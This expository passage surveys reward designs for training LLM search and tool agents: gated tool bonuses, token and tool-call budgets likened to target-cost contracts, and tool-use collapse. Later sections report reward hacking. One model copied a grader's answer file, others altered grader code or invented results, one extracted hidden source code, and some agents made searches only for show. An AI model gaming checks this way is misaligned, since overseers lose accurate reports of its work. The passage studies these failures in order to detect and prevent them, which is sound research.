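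One paper tested a reward that gave 1 for the right choice and up to 0.5 more for using suitable tools, but gave the tool part only if the choice was right. It compared this reward with three alternatives on questions about general knowledge, science and medicine.

| Reward | Behaviour | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, plus tool bonus of 0.5 with gate | Steady improvement | 89.60% |
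| Right choice, plus tool bonus of 1 with gate | Similar | 86.90% |
| Right choice only | Short responses, with the model judging without a search | Noticeably lower |
| Right choice, plus tool bonus of 0.5 without gate | Excessive searching in training and testing | Lower than with the gate |

Hu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two gated versions, so doubling the bonus made little difference. In their main results, they report 91.33% for the same 7-billion-parameter judge on the same three sets, so differences of a couple of points probably mean little. The ungated reward could range from −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that poor tool use lowered the model's reward, yet the model still searched too much.

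Training on outcomes alone produced too little searching in one project and too much in the other, probably because an outcome reward doesn't specify how much to search. A judge that picks between two answers can guess right half the time, so it can do fairly well without evidence. Verma's agent had to produce a fact, and Verma suggests that one more search occasionally helped its score and rarely hurt it. The gated reward gives credit for searching only when the judge also chooses correctly. Hu and colleagues don't claim that this eliminates gaming.

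Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted more searching. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for web research, where a search engine may miss a page because the query uses a different name for the same person. The agent often has to reword its query many times, so they paid it for persistence:

**search bonus = min(0.005 × tool calls, 0.15) × accuracy reward**

A judge model grades the final answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times the grade. A fully right answer earns a bonus of 0.045 after 10 tool calls and 0.135 after 30, and further calls add nothing. A wrong answer earns no bonus. Because the bonus is capped, extra tool calls can't lift an answer above one with a higher grade. An answer graded 0.75 with the full bonus earns 0.78, less than the 0.9 for a fully right answer with no tool calls. Nong and colleagues, unlike Verma, apply their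 penalties for malformed and repetitive output whether or not the answer is right, so a failed attempt can still lose points.

The trained agent beat the model it started from on three sets of web-research questions, by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points. It also beat a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on two of the three.

| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
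| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| After training | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Trained with half the text allowance per attempt | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Trained with all old search results kept in view | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

The last two rows come from the ablations, which are runs that remove one feature to measure its effect. With half the text allowance, only 67% of attempts ended in a valid answer, compared with 99.9% for the full version. The full version shows the agent all its own reasoning but only its five most recent tool results, and removing that feature lowered scores by up to 10 points. Every run included the search bonus, so the ablations don't show whether the bonus or its gate helped.

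The bonus seems to have had a limited role. The full agent averaged 54.9 tool calls per question, and the bonus can't directly explain the calls beyond 30, where it stops growing. With the same bonus, the agent that kept all its old results in view averaged 29.5. Nong and colleagues think that shorter, cleaner context helped the full agent keep searching. In attempts with more than 40 calls, however, the agent's notes preserved the relevant evidence from deleted results in only 21 of 32 cases.

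Limiting the bonus to correct answers doesn't stop effort inflation on questions the agent already answers correctly. Nong and colleagues compare 16 attempts at each question, using a variant of GRPO that also rescales rewards within the group. Suppose all 16 are right, half with 10 tool calls and half with 30. The rewards are 0.945 and 1.035, which rescaling turns into −1 and +1. Training then favours 30 calls even if two would have been enough. The cap limits this waste but doesn't remove it. Penalties for exceeding a budget would address it more directly.

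### When every attempt fails

A gated bonus gives no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, because all the attempts score zero. *VeriGate* measured how often this happens with eight attempts per problem. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so on 41.7%. On a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 79.2%. One pass through the training problems lowered these figures by 2 to 6 percentage points. An additive blend would still rank the failed attempts by process score, which is useful if the score is sound but otherwise reinforces bad habits.

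Verma acknowledges this limit and suggests training the agent on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. The graded marks in LexiHorizon are a form of partial credit, since a partly right answer earns part of the bonus.

VeriGate reverses the gate by using step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. A second model then scores the steps in those attempts, and the agent learns from the scores. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the agent learns only from which ones reached the right answer. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so an early step gets credit for leading to good work. The method then rescales these credits within the group of attempts.

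They tested this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six sets of maths problems. The averages below follow from the six separate scores they report.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong answers only | 24.8% |
| Step scores on every problem | 21.7% |
| Step scores only where every attempt failed (VeriGate) | 27.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score, on every problem | 10.0% |
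| Step scores multiplied into one score, only where every attempt failed | 26.7% |

Without the gate, step scores did worse than outcome-only training, but with it, even the crude single score did better. Deciding when the scores count therefore mattered more than how the method combined them. Adding the outcome reward to every step score on every problem, at several weights, brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

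The paper reports gains in average accuracy of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, but the average rose by only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The reported figures match the average of the relative gains on each test, which gives great weight to tests with low scores. For example, one 50% gain on AIME was a rise from 6.67% to 10%, or one more right answer out of 30.

The method also relies on the step judge where the judge is least reliable. The judge's scores matched correctness reasonably well on ordinary competition problems but often didn't on harder ones, where every attempt is likely to fail. Adding up the scores of later steps may encourage padding. If every step in two failed solutions scores 0.5, the first step gets a credit of 2 in a four-step solution and 4 in an eight-step one. Rescaling removes changes that affect all the attempts equally, but not an advantage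 that one attempt gains by being longer.

The gate did reduce gaming of the step judge. The researchers scored solutions with the judge used in training and with a different one. The model trained on the single multiplied score without a gate averaged 0.51 with the training judge and 0.03 with the other, which suggests that it had learned what the training judge in particular scored highly. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 with the training judge and 0.14 with the other. But each model got fewer than 2% of these answers right, so more convincing steps had not yet led to more correct answers.

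### What the gate can't check

Gating the bonus on the outcome keeps a flawed process score from rewarding wrong answers, but it makes a flawed outcome check more dangerous. An agent that passes the check without doing the work earns both the outcome reward and the bonus. With the earlier weights, an attempt that cheats its way past the check with a process score of 0.2 earns 0.68 under either rule. An honest attempt that fails with a process score of 0.95 earns 0.38 under the additive blend and nothing under the gate. Cheating therefore earns 0.30 more than honest failure under the blend and 0.68 more under the gate.

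None of these projects had a perfect check. Hu and colleagues' judge could search, ignore what it found, guess, and still earn the tool bonus half the time. Verma's F1 measure compares words, so an agent that answers from memory passes as easily as one that found the evidence. Only the separate grounding bonus distinguishes them. Nong and colleagues used a judge model and told it to ignore any instructions hidden in the agent's answer, such as a request for full marks. VeriGate's check of maths answers is harder to fool, but it can still approve a right answer reached through faulty steps.

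### Bonuses paid on acceptance

A client who pays a performance bonus only after accepting the finished work is also using a gate. The US Navy's milestone payments on its two late destroyers had no gate. In the alliance example, sharing savings only if quality reached the minimum would have been a gate, but a supplier one point short would have lost its whole share. Verma's gradual gate avoids that sudden loss by releasing more of the bonus as the answer improves.

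For a supplier, the main drawback of a gate is risk. If the earlier rewards were payments in millions of pounds, a supplier working like policy A would receive £0.8 million under either rule for each of the 30% of jobs that succeeded. For each of the rest, it would receive £0.2 million under the additive blend and nothing under the gate. The gate would therefore cut its average pay from £0.38 million to £0.24 million and raise the variance by 78%. In the earlier effort-and-risk model, the supplier's cost of risk is proportional to the variance, so it would want a larger fee to cover both the lower average pay and the added risk. An agent in training needs no such fee, but it learns less under the gate because every failure earns the same reward of zero.

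A supplier that fails acceptance can usually fix the work and resubmit it, and the bonus gives it a reason to do so. In these training methods, an attempt ends when the agent gives its answer. The agent learns from a failed attempt only if another attempt at the same task did better, or if a second signal distinguishes between failures, as in VeriGate.

The parties to a contract can also change the condition for a bonus. The San Antonio shipbuilder earned delivery incentives after the Navy agreed to later deadlines. The Navy also accepted the Somerset before its paint began to peel. An agent can't negotiate its test, but over thousands of attempts it has many chances to find a weakness in the test, and GRPO reinforces whatever passes.

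## Token and tool-call budgets that work like target costs

Nong and colleagues' search bonus stopped growing at 30 tool calls, whether a question needed two calls or 50. If researchers estimate what each task needs, the reward can count a tenth call as waste on an easy question but not on a hard one. A target cost similarly lets the parties to a building project judge spending against an estimate for that project. Existing designs set budgets in tokens or tool calls. They differ in how they treat an agent that finishes under budget and in whether the budget changes during training.

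### Length targets that punish savings

The simplest rule deducts marks for missing a target length in either direction. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on maths and coding problems. Each prompt told the model how many tokens to think for, and the reward was

**reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|**

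The task reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a right answer earns 1.00 at 4,000 tokens and 0.70 at either 3,000 or 5,000. Under an even pain-gain share, a supplier whose costs came in a quarter below target would keep half the saving. This reward instead penalizes finishing early as much as running over, so a model that finds the answer quickly does best by padding its response to 4,000 tokens.

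The rule is a poor way to cut costs, but it suits the researchers' goal of letting users choose how long the model thinks. Someone who asks for 4,000 tokens of thought on a hard proof may not want 1,000.

The blend adds a length penalty to the task reward, so length can outweigh the answer. Missing the target by 3,333 tokens cancels the whole task reward. One of the two main runs used targets of up to 10,000 tokens. With a 10,000-token target, a right answer of 6,000 tokens earns −0.20, less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer of exactly 10,000 tokens.

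GRPO weakens the target further. If all 16 answers to a prompt run over, the target cancels out, as any shared budget with a linear penalty does, and each extra token still lowers the reward by 0.0003. Neither run taught the model to keep to a requested length, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute to the runs being too short.

### Charging more for overruns

INTELLECT-2 took its rule from L1, an earlier method by Aggarwal and Welleck. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes of L1. The exact mode is the rule above, while the max mode penalises only answers longer than the target and gives no reward for wrong answers. The paper compares max mode with other rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging the results over four maths tests.

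| Training rule | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and count them as wrong | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| L1's max mode, 4,096-token version | 51.4% | 1,245 |
| Bonus for right answers within 4,096 tokens | 58.7% | 3,636 |
| The same bonus with a moving target | 60.3% | 3,520 |

A right answer earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within the length limit, and a wrong answer earns −0.5. A long right answer therefore still scores higher than a wrong one, whereas cutting answers off at the limit treats it as a failure. Like other lump sums, the bonus doesn't reward savings below the limit or small cuts to answers far above it. Even so, average length fell by nearly two-thirds.

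Another design, *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), penalizes both overruns and shortfalls. It gives 0.70 for a right answer, 0.15 for correct layout, and up to 0.15 for keeping to the token budget. The budget part falls with the square of the miss, and overruns count 16 times as heavily as shortfalls. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a right answer loses 0.009 at 3,000 tokens and 0.15 at 5,000. Longer answers lose no more than that, just as the minimum fee in an American cost-plus-incentive-fee contract limits how much fee a contractor can lose. Unlike INTELLECT-2's rule, this one never lets length outweigh correctness, because a wrong answer earns at most 0.30 and a right one at least 0.70.

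### How CARE-PO estimates a budget for each task

A single token limit can't be right for every task. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate tool-call budget for each training task. They first measured waste in 221 attempts by two models at GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, calculations and file reading. A judge model classified 68% of the calls as removable. The most common kind of removable call brought no new information, and 42% of the attempts containing such calls failed. The failure rate was 68% for attempts with repeated calls and 74% for attempts that ignored a useful clue.

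To set a budget, the researchers took a recorded successful attempt at the task from a public dataset. A judge model reduced it to the essential steps, and the number of steps became the candidate budget. The judge also listed the evidence an agent has to find with tools, leaving out common knowledge and facts in the question. A second prompt told the judge to presume the candidate was too low and to look for gaps in the chain of steps. If it found one, it estimated again with a looser budget. The researchers dropped any task whose budget rose to the number of calls in the recorded attempt.

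They then kept only tasks with at least two pieces of evidence to find, a budget of at least one call per piece, and a recorded attempt that used at least twice the budget. Of about 64,000 candidates, 1,825 passed, and the researchers trained on 300 of them. The recorded attempts at these 300 averaged 10.5 calls, and the budgets averaged 4. Every training task therefore had a lot of waste to remove, unlike many real questions.

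### The reward in CARE-PO

The reward multiplies the value of the answer by an efficiency factor:

**reward = value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (1 − u))]**

**u = charged calls / budget + share of the evidence missing**

Here u is the cost divided by the budget, with repeated calls counted twice, and g sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. Because tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A right answer has a value of 1, and a wrong one has a value of up to 0.30, in proportion to the evidence found. Any right answer therefore earns more than any wrong one, since it earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns less than 0.45. A wrong answer given without any calls earns nothing.

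The table shows what right answers earn with g = 1 and a budget of five calls.

| How the agent got the right answer | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| 5 calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 calls, two of them repeats, all the evidence | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 10 calls, all the evidence | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 2 calls, none of the listed evidence | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| No calls | 1.0 | 1.00 |

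Without the charge for missing evidence, a right answer with no calls would earn 1.38, the most in the table. With the charge, a lucky guess still earns as much as careful work that uses the whole budget. Suppose an agent can get 70% of such questions right with ten calls, or 50% by guessing without searching. Searching earns about 0.43 per question, plus at most 0.06 in partial credit for failures, while guessing earns 0.50. An agent that would have to go far over budget therefore has little to gain from searching.

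The evidence list comes from one recorded attempt, so an agent that reaches the answer by a quicker route through different sources receives the full penalty for missing evidence, as the second-to-last row shows.

As another safeguard, the researchers add the recorded success to each group of the agent's own eight attempts and score it by the same rule. The recorded success uses 10.5 calls on a budget of four and earns about 0.54. If all eight attempts fail without searching, it raises the group's average, so training discourages the failed attempts. Training can reinforce the recorded success but never discourages it. The safeguard is weaker when the agent guesses correctly without searching, because those guesses earn more than the recorded success.

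CARE-PO also lets the user choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. During training, the low tag sets g to 1.5 and the high tag sets it to about 0.67. A right answer in ten calls earns a reward of 0.55 under the low tag and 0.71 under the high tag. A right answer in two calls earns 1.36 under the low tag and 1.19 under the high tag. A right answer that uses exactly the budget earns 1.00 under either tag. Near the budget, an extra call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high tag.

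### What CARE-PO achieved

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model for 500 steps each and tested each one three times on 165 GAIA questions. They compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with OTC-PO, an earlier method that sets its budget at the fewest calls used in any successful attempt in the group. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls per question.

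| Parameters | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low tag | CARE-PO, high tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the agent made fewer calls and got more questions right. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model with the low tag, calls fell by 59% with no statistically significant difference in success. The largest gain, 6.1 points, is about ten questions. The high tag was supposed to improve answers by using more calls, but it did so only at 9 billion parameters. At 4 billion the extra calls brought no gain, and at 27 billion the low tag got more questions right with fewer calls.

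Before training, the 9-billion-parameter agent used up its limit of 20 calls on 15.6% of the questions and got almost all of those wrong. With the low tag, it reached the limit on 1.4% of questions, and this drop accounts for more than half of the calls saved. A judge model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as uninformative, but 21% as necessary.

The lost necessary calls may explain the results on four other question sets, where most questions need only two steps. At 9 billion parameters, CARE-PO lowered the success rate on all four sets under both tags. This model also cut calls the most, to 23% of the original number under the low tag, compared with 48% at 4 billion parameters and 35% at 27 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model had no significant drop in success rate and improved on three of the four sets under the high tag. The 27-billion-parameter model showed no significant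 change. An agent trained only on wasteful tasks cannot learn that some tasks have no unnecessary calls.

Telling the agent about a budget was much less effective than training it with one. When the researchers stated a call budget in the prompt of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell to 35.4% and its calls rose slightly, to 8.5.

The researchers also removed the charge for missing evidence from the 9-billion-parameter run. Success hardly changed (39.6% against 39.8%), and calls rose from 3.4 to 4.0. The extra calls all came on questions the agent got wrong, so the charge mainly made the agent give up sooner on questions it was failing. They tested this only at a size where even OTC-PO kept using tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the charge prevents an agent from abandoning tools altogether.

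### A budget that grows with the reference solution

CARE-PO rewards savings below the budget, but Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) penalize only overruns in *Synthesize and Reward*. They trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to work with 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a shop. Part of the reward was the share of necessary steps the agent completed. On its own, this would encourage the agent to make as many calls as possible, as Dariani and colleagues' chemistry agent did.

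Each task came with a correct sequence of calls, and the budget was 1.5 times the length of that sequence, rounded up. A four-call task had a budget of six calls, and a ten-call task had a budget of 15. The penalty was proportional to the overrun as a fraction of the budget, so going two calls over budget drew a penalty of a third of a unit on the four-call task and about an eighth on the ten-call task. The slack left room for calls that gather information, which longer tasks need more of.

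In contract terms, this is a pain share with no gain share. An agent that finishes in three calls when the reference solution has four gains nothing and loses credit for any step it skipped. This discourages skimping but gives the agent no reason to find a shorter method. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that removing the growing budget lowered scores by about nine points in aggregate across three benchmarks. Like the chemistry experiment, the method needs a known correct sequence, which is easy to produce for simulated services and hard for open-ended research.

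### Budgets that follow the agent's own best attempts

Estimating a budget for each task takes a judge model and a recorded success. Some researchers avoid this by taking the budget from the agent's own successful attempts during training. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, compare each right answer with the cheapest right answer in its group of eight:

**tool factor = 2 / (1 + e^d)**

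Here d is the overrun as a fraction of the fewest calls any right answer took. If the fewest was five, a five-call answer gets a factor of 1, a ten-call answer gets 0.54 and a 20-call answer gets 0.09. A second factor does the same for tokens. The reward is the product of the two factors, or zero if the answer is wrong.

The researchers first fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter web-research agent, on the most efficient correct attempt at each question, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward above. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds.

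| Test | Original agent | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 71.3%, 14.3 rounds | 77.0%, 10.2 rounds | 79.0%, 5.9 rounds |
| BrowseComp | 41.0%, 63.7 rounds | 42.8%, 61.3 rounds | 44.7%, 47.6 rounds |
| GAIA, 103 text questions | 68.2%, 20.6 rounds | 66.0%, 21.8 rounds | 70.9%, 10.6 rounds |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 500 questions | 35.8%, 23.9 rounds | 36.6%, 27.2 rounds | 37.6%, 19.8 rounds |

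Nearly all of the saving on three of the four tests came from reinforcement learning. The accuracy gains are small, and the 2.7-point gain on GAIA is about three questions.

The researchers tested the budget separately by training another 30-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the budget, the agent took 43–59% more rounds on three of the tests and was 0.5 to 1.1 points more accurate. On GAIA, it took 26% more rounds and was 5.8 points less accurate. The budget therefore saved a large share of the calls with little or no loss of accuracy.

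The formula has a problem when one attempt gets the right answer without any calls, because the smallest number of calls is then zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add a tiny constant, for which they suggest 0.00000001. A right answer with a single call then has an enormous relative overrun and a factor of practically zero, so training treats it the same as a wrong answer. The rule encourages the agent to answer from memory when it can, as Xie and colleagues want. But it rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge, and one lucky guess cuts the reward to practically zero for every attempt that made calls.

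### Agents that stop using tools

OTC-PO uses the same kind of budget, but when Ye and colleagues used it to train a 27-billion-parameter model, the agent almost stopped calling tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. A 1,000-step run ended the same way, and success on the training tasks also fell. The OTC-PO figures in the GAIA table come from a version saved before tool use collapsed. In the 1,000-step run with CARE-PO, the agent levelled off at about three calls per attempt, and fewer than 1% of attempts made no calls.

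GRPO makes such a collapse hard to reverse, because when no attempt includes a tool call, the agent gets no evidence that a search would have helped. CARE-PO provides that evidence with a recorded success from outside the agent's own attempts.

The moving budget probably contributed to the collapse, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. OTC-PO also lacked the recorded success and the penalty for missing evidence, and the version that collapsed was Ye and colleagues' own reimplementation. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents trained with OTC-PO kept using tools. The largest model may know more answers from memory, which would set the group's budget to zero more often, and both methods used a higher learning rate at that size. SlimSearcher, which has the same kind of moving budget, still made ten rounds on GAIA.

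Removing SlimSearcher's check for a correct answer caused a much faster collapse. The agent averaged 0.07 rounds per GAIA question and got 13.6% right, because answering immediately was the quickest way to save calls.

### Whether a ratchet effect appears

Moving budgets clearly produce one half of the ratchet effect, because a good result makes the next target harder. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the token budget at the median length of the correct answers in each group, and describes this budget as tightening itself as the model improves. A correct answer shorter than the median earns a reward between 0.8 and 1, and one at or above the median earns nothing.

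Suppose the right answers in a group have 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. The budget is the median, 1,000, so the two shortest earn 1.00 and 0.96 and the rest earn 0. If training later makes every answer 20% shorter, the budget falls to 800, and an 800-token answer that used to earn 1.00 now earns 0. On a problem so difficult that only one answer in the group is right, that answer's length is the median, so it isn't below the budget and earns 0, the same as the wrong ones.

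Unlike a supplier, though, the agent has no reason to hold back, because each update depends only on current scores, and the shorter correct answers score best. A moving budget in training therefore risks cutting token and tool use too far, whereas a ratchet in a contract risks too little effort.

Results from Zheng and colleagues hint at such overcutting. With the self-tightening budget, the 9-billion-parameter model used 46% fewer tokens on five tests, and its average accuracy stayed at 82.8%. But the balance between accuracy and length was best around steps 16 to 24 of runs that lasted 40 to 60 steps, so further tightening seems to have worsened it. They also tested ThinkPrune, which counts answers over a limit as wrong and lowers the limit in three stages. It cut tokens by 64% and accuracy by 7.2 points.

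Liu and colleagues' moving target also tightened. They sort problems by how many of eight attempts succeed, and every 20 steps they set each class's target to the shortest length that they expect to fit at least one right answer. For medium problems, the target fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 during training. For hard problems, it stayed near the 16,384-token maximum because the rule assumes that only one answer in eight is right, so the target has to be long enough for all eight. A problem that the agent learns to solve six times out of eight moves into the easy class and gets a much shorter target. The target for that problem therefore ratchets down only after the agent has shown that it can do the task.

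Tightening a budget does less harm when the agent knows what the budget is. Wen and colleagues lowered the budget from 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in four stages, but stated it in each prompt and inserted markers showing how much was left. On a standard maths test, the model kept to a 2,000-token budget on 47% of problems after the first stage and 87% after the last, with higher accuracy. Its accuracy with a 10,000-token budget was 84.6% after the first stage and 85.2% after the last. The model could learn to write briefly for small budgets and still write at length for large ones, whereas a model trained with a hidden budget can't match its style to the budget.

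### Matching the contract terms

Each main term of a target-cost contract has a counterpart in CARE-PO. The table's last column shows the effect on a right answer with g = 1 and a budget of five calls.

| Contract term | Counterpart in CARE-PO | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target cost | The reference budget | 5 calls earn 1.00 |
| Share fraction | The price of one more call near the budget | The sixth call costs 0.10 |
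| Share bands | A price that falls further from the budget | The 11th call costs 0.04 and the 16th 0.006 |
| Disallowed cost | Repeated calls, which count twice | A repeated sixth call costs 0.19 |

Counting a repeated call twice roughly doubles the agent's penalty for it, much as disallowing a cost doubles the supplier's loss at an even split. The bands resemble the limit on losses in an alliance more than an American price ceiling, because an agent far over budget loses almost no reward for the next call.

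The share matters less in training than in a contract. If eight attempts all succeed, half with five calls and half with six, the rewards are 1.00 and 0.90. Leaving aside the recorded attempt, GRPO rescales these to +1 and −1, as it would for any other value of g. A steeper curve changes the training only when attempts also differ in success, evidence found or effort tag. In a contract, by contrast, a supplier with a 10% share has a weak incentive even if savings are the only thing left to compete on.

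The biggest difference is that the agent, unlike a construction firm, doesn't negotiate its target, so it can't argue for a loose one. Even a loose budget wouldn't favour one attempt over another, because all attempts at a task share it. Ye and colleagues add that an error in the budget changes the strength of the pressure to save calls but not its direction.

That holds for attempts with the same outcome and evidence, but not between research and guessing. Suppose a task needs six calls. With a budget of six, honest work earns 1.00, the same as a lucky guess. If the judge wrongly sets the budget at three, honest work earns 0.62 and the guess still earns 1.00. A target that is too low therefore pushes an agent towards guessing, much as an underpriced contract pushes a builder towards thinner concrete. The agent can't object, so someone else has to notice the mistake.

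In INTELLECT-2, volunteers around the world generated the attempts by running the model on their own computers, so they were real suppliers. The system was designed to reward valid batches and penalise invalid ones. Longer answers took more computing time, so contributors had a reason to cut answers short, just as a fixed-price supplier has a reason to skimp on work. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked that each answer either reached the maximum length or ended where the model's probability of stopping was above 10%. Contributors whose work failed the checks lost their place in the training run.

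## Using process checks to stop agents gaming the final check

When the final check is weak, an effort budget can make cheating more rewarding, because cheating often takes fewer steps than honest work. In one task from Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two calls. SlimSearcher's reward compares each right answer with the one in its group that took the least effort. It would have given the copied answer full reward and cut the reward for an honest one by more than 90%.

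The copied answer was correct, so a stricter test of the answer would not have caught the agent. Thaman caught it because the test environment logs every file an agent opens. Checks on how the agent worked can supplement checks on its result, but training on them gives the agent a second check to game.

### Gaming in recent models

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and speeding up code. The logs showed whether an agent had read the grader's files, changed the grader's code, invented the results of a step it had skipped, or used one of several other exploits. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models'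 later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but had more data and tighter limits. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models gamed more often. Sonnet 4.5's gaming rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models, though it could explain the increase for a model near zero.

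Newer models still do this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

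| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so a client who accepted every passing result would badly misjudge what the model can do. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

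### Search agents that call tools for show

A search agent can make every call its trainers expect and ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. Rewards for correct answers and well-formed calls don't prevent it, since an agent can earn both by running a few searches, ignoring them and answering correctly from memory.

Their remedy is to make the agent keep a record. Each document a tool returns gets an identification number. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the last results were helpful and, if so, cite the numbers of the documents it will use. Three scores depend on this record.

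The citation score gives +1 for each step with a properly formed record and −1 for each step without one. A properly formed record cites only documents that exist, and cites them only if the agent called the results helpful. The score is the average over the steps, or zero if the agent never searched.

The evidence score tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the documents. Suppose the agent calls a result helpful with a probability of 0.9. The trainers replace the cited text with something irrelevant and measure the probability again. If it drops to 0.2, the agent scores 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9, the agent scores zero. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the trainers instead insert a relevant-looking passage, and the agent gets credit if its probability of saying "helpful" rises. In the main experiments, they ran this test on one randomly chosen step per attempt.

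The answer score mixes two judgements by a language model. One is whether the cited documents support the answer, and the other is whether the answer is correct:

**reward = (citation score + evidence score + answer score) / 3**

**answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness**

The weight α falls as the agent gets more answers right, so training gradually shifts from rewarding supported answers to rewarding correct ones. Zhao and colleagues used a similar fade for their video editor, but here the agent's accuracy determines how fast α falls, and the first two scores never fade.

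The result is an additive blend, so a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. If α has fallen almost to zero, a right answer from memory with no search earns 0.33, while a wrong answer with perfect citations and an evidence score of 0.5 earns 0.50. Gating the reward on correctness would prevent this.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on those two sets and five others. The agent could search the web, read pages, and query a local library and a database of linked facts. They compared it with DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained only on format and correct answers, and with a version of DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools. The averages below are calculated from the seven separate results.

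| Agent | Correct answers according to a judge model | Word overlap with the reference (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples, no reinforcement learning | 41.9% | 35.5 |
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 61.8% | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools | 60.2% | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4% | 57.2 |

The extra tools didn't help the agent trained on outcomes, which made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page reader. The Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly. On two sets of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's scores by 7.1 and 4.5 points and the Proof-of-Use agent's by only 1.7 and 0.4.

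Part of the accuracy gain may come from the Proof-of-Use agent's earlier training. It first imitated worked examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5, whereas the researchers trained the comparison agent from scratch. Imitation alone did poorly, but it may have given the reinforcement learning a better start.

In the ablations, training without the support score was unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed equal mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off lower. Running the evidence test on two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. The researchers present these comparisons as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

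In the most direct test of gaming, Ma and colleagues replaced all tool output with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues report seeing this difference consistently, but they show only one step as an example and give no rate. The experiments therefore show better answers and more varied tool use, but only suggest that decorative searching declined.

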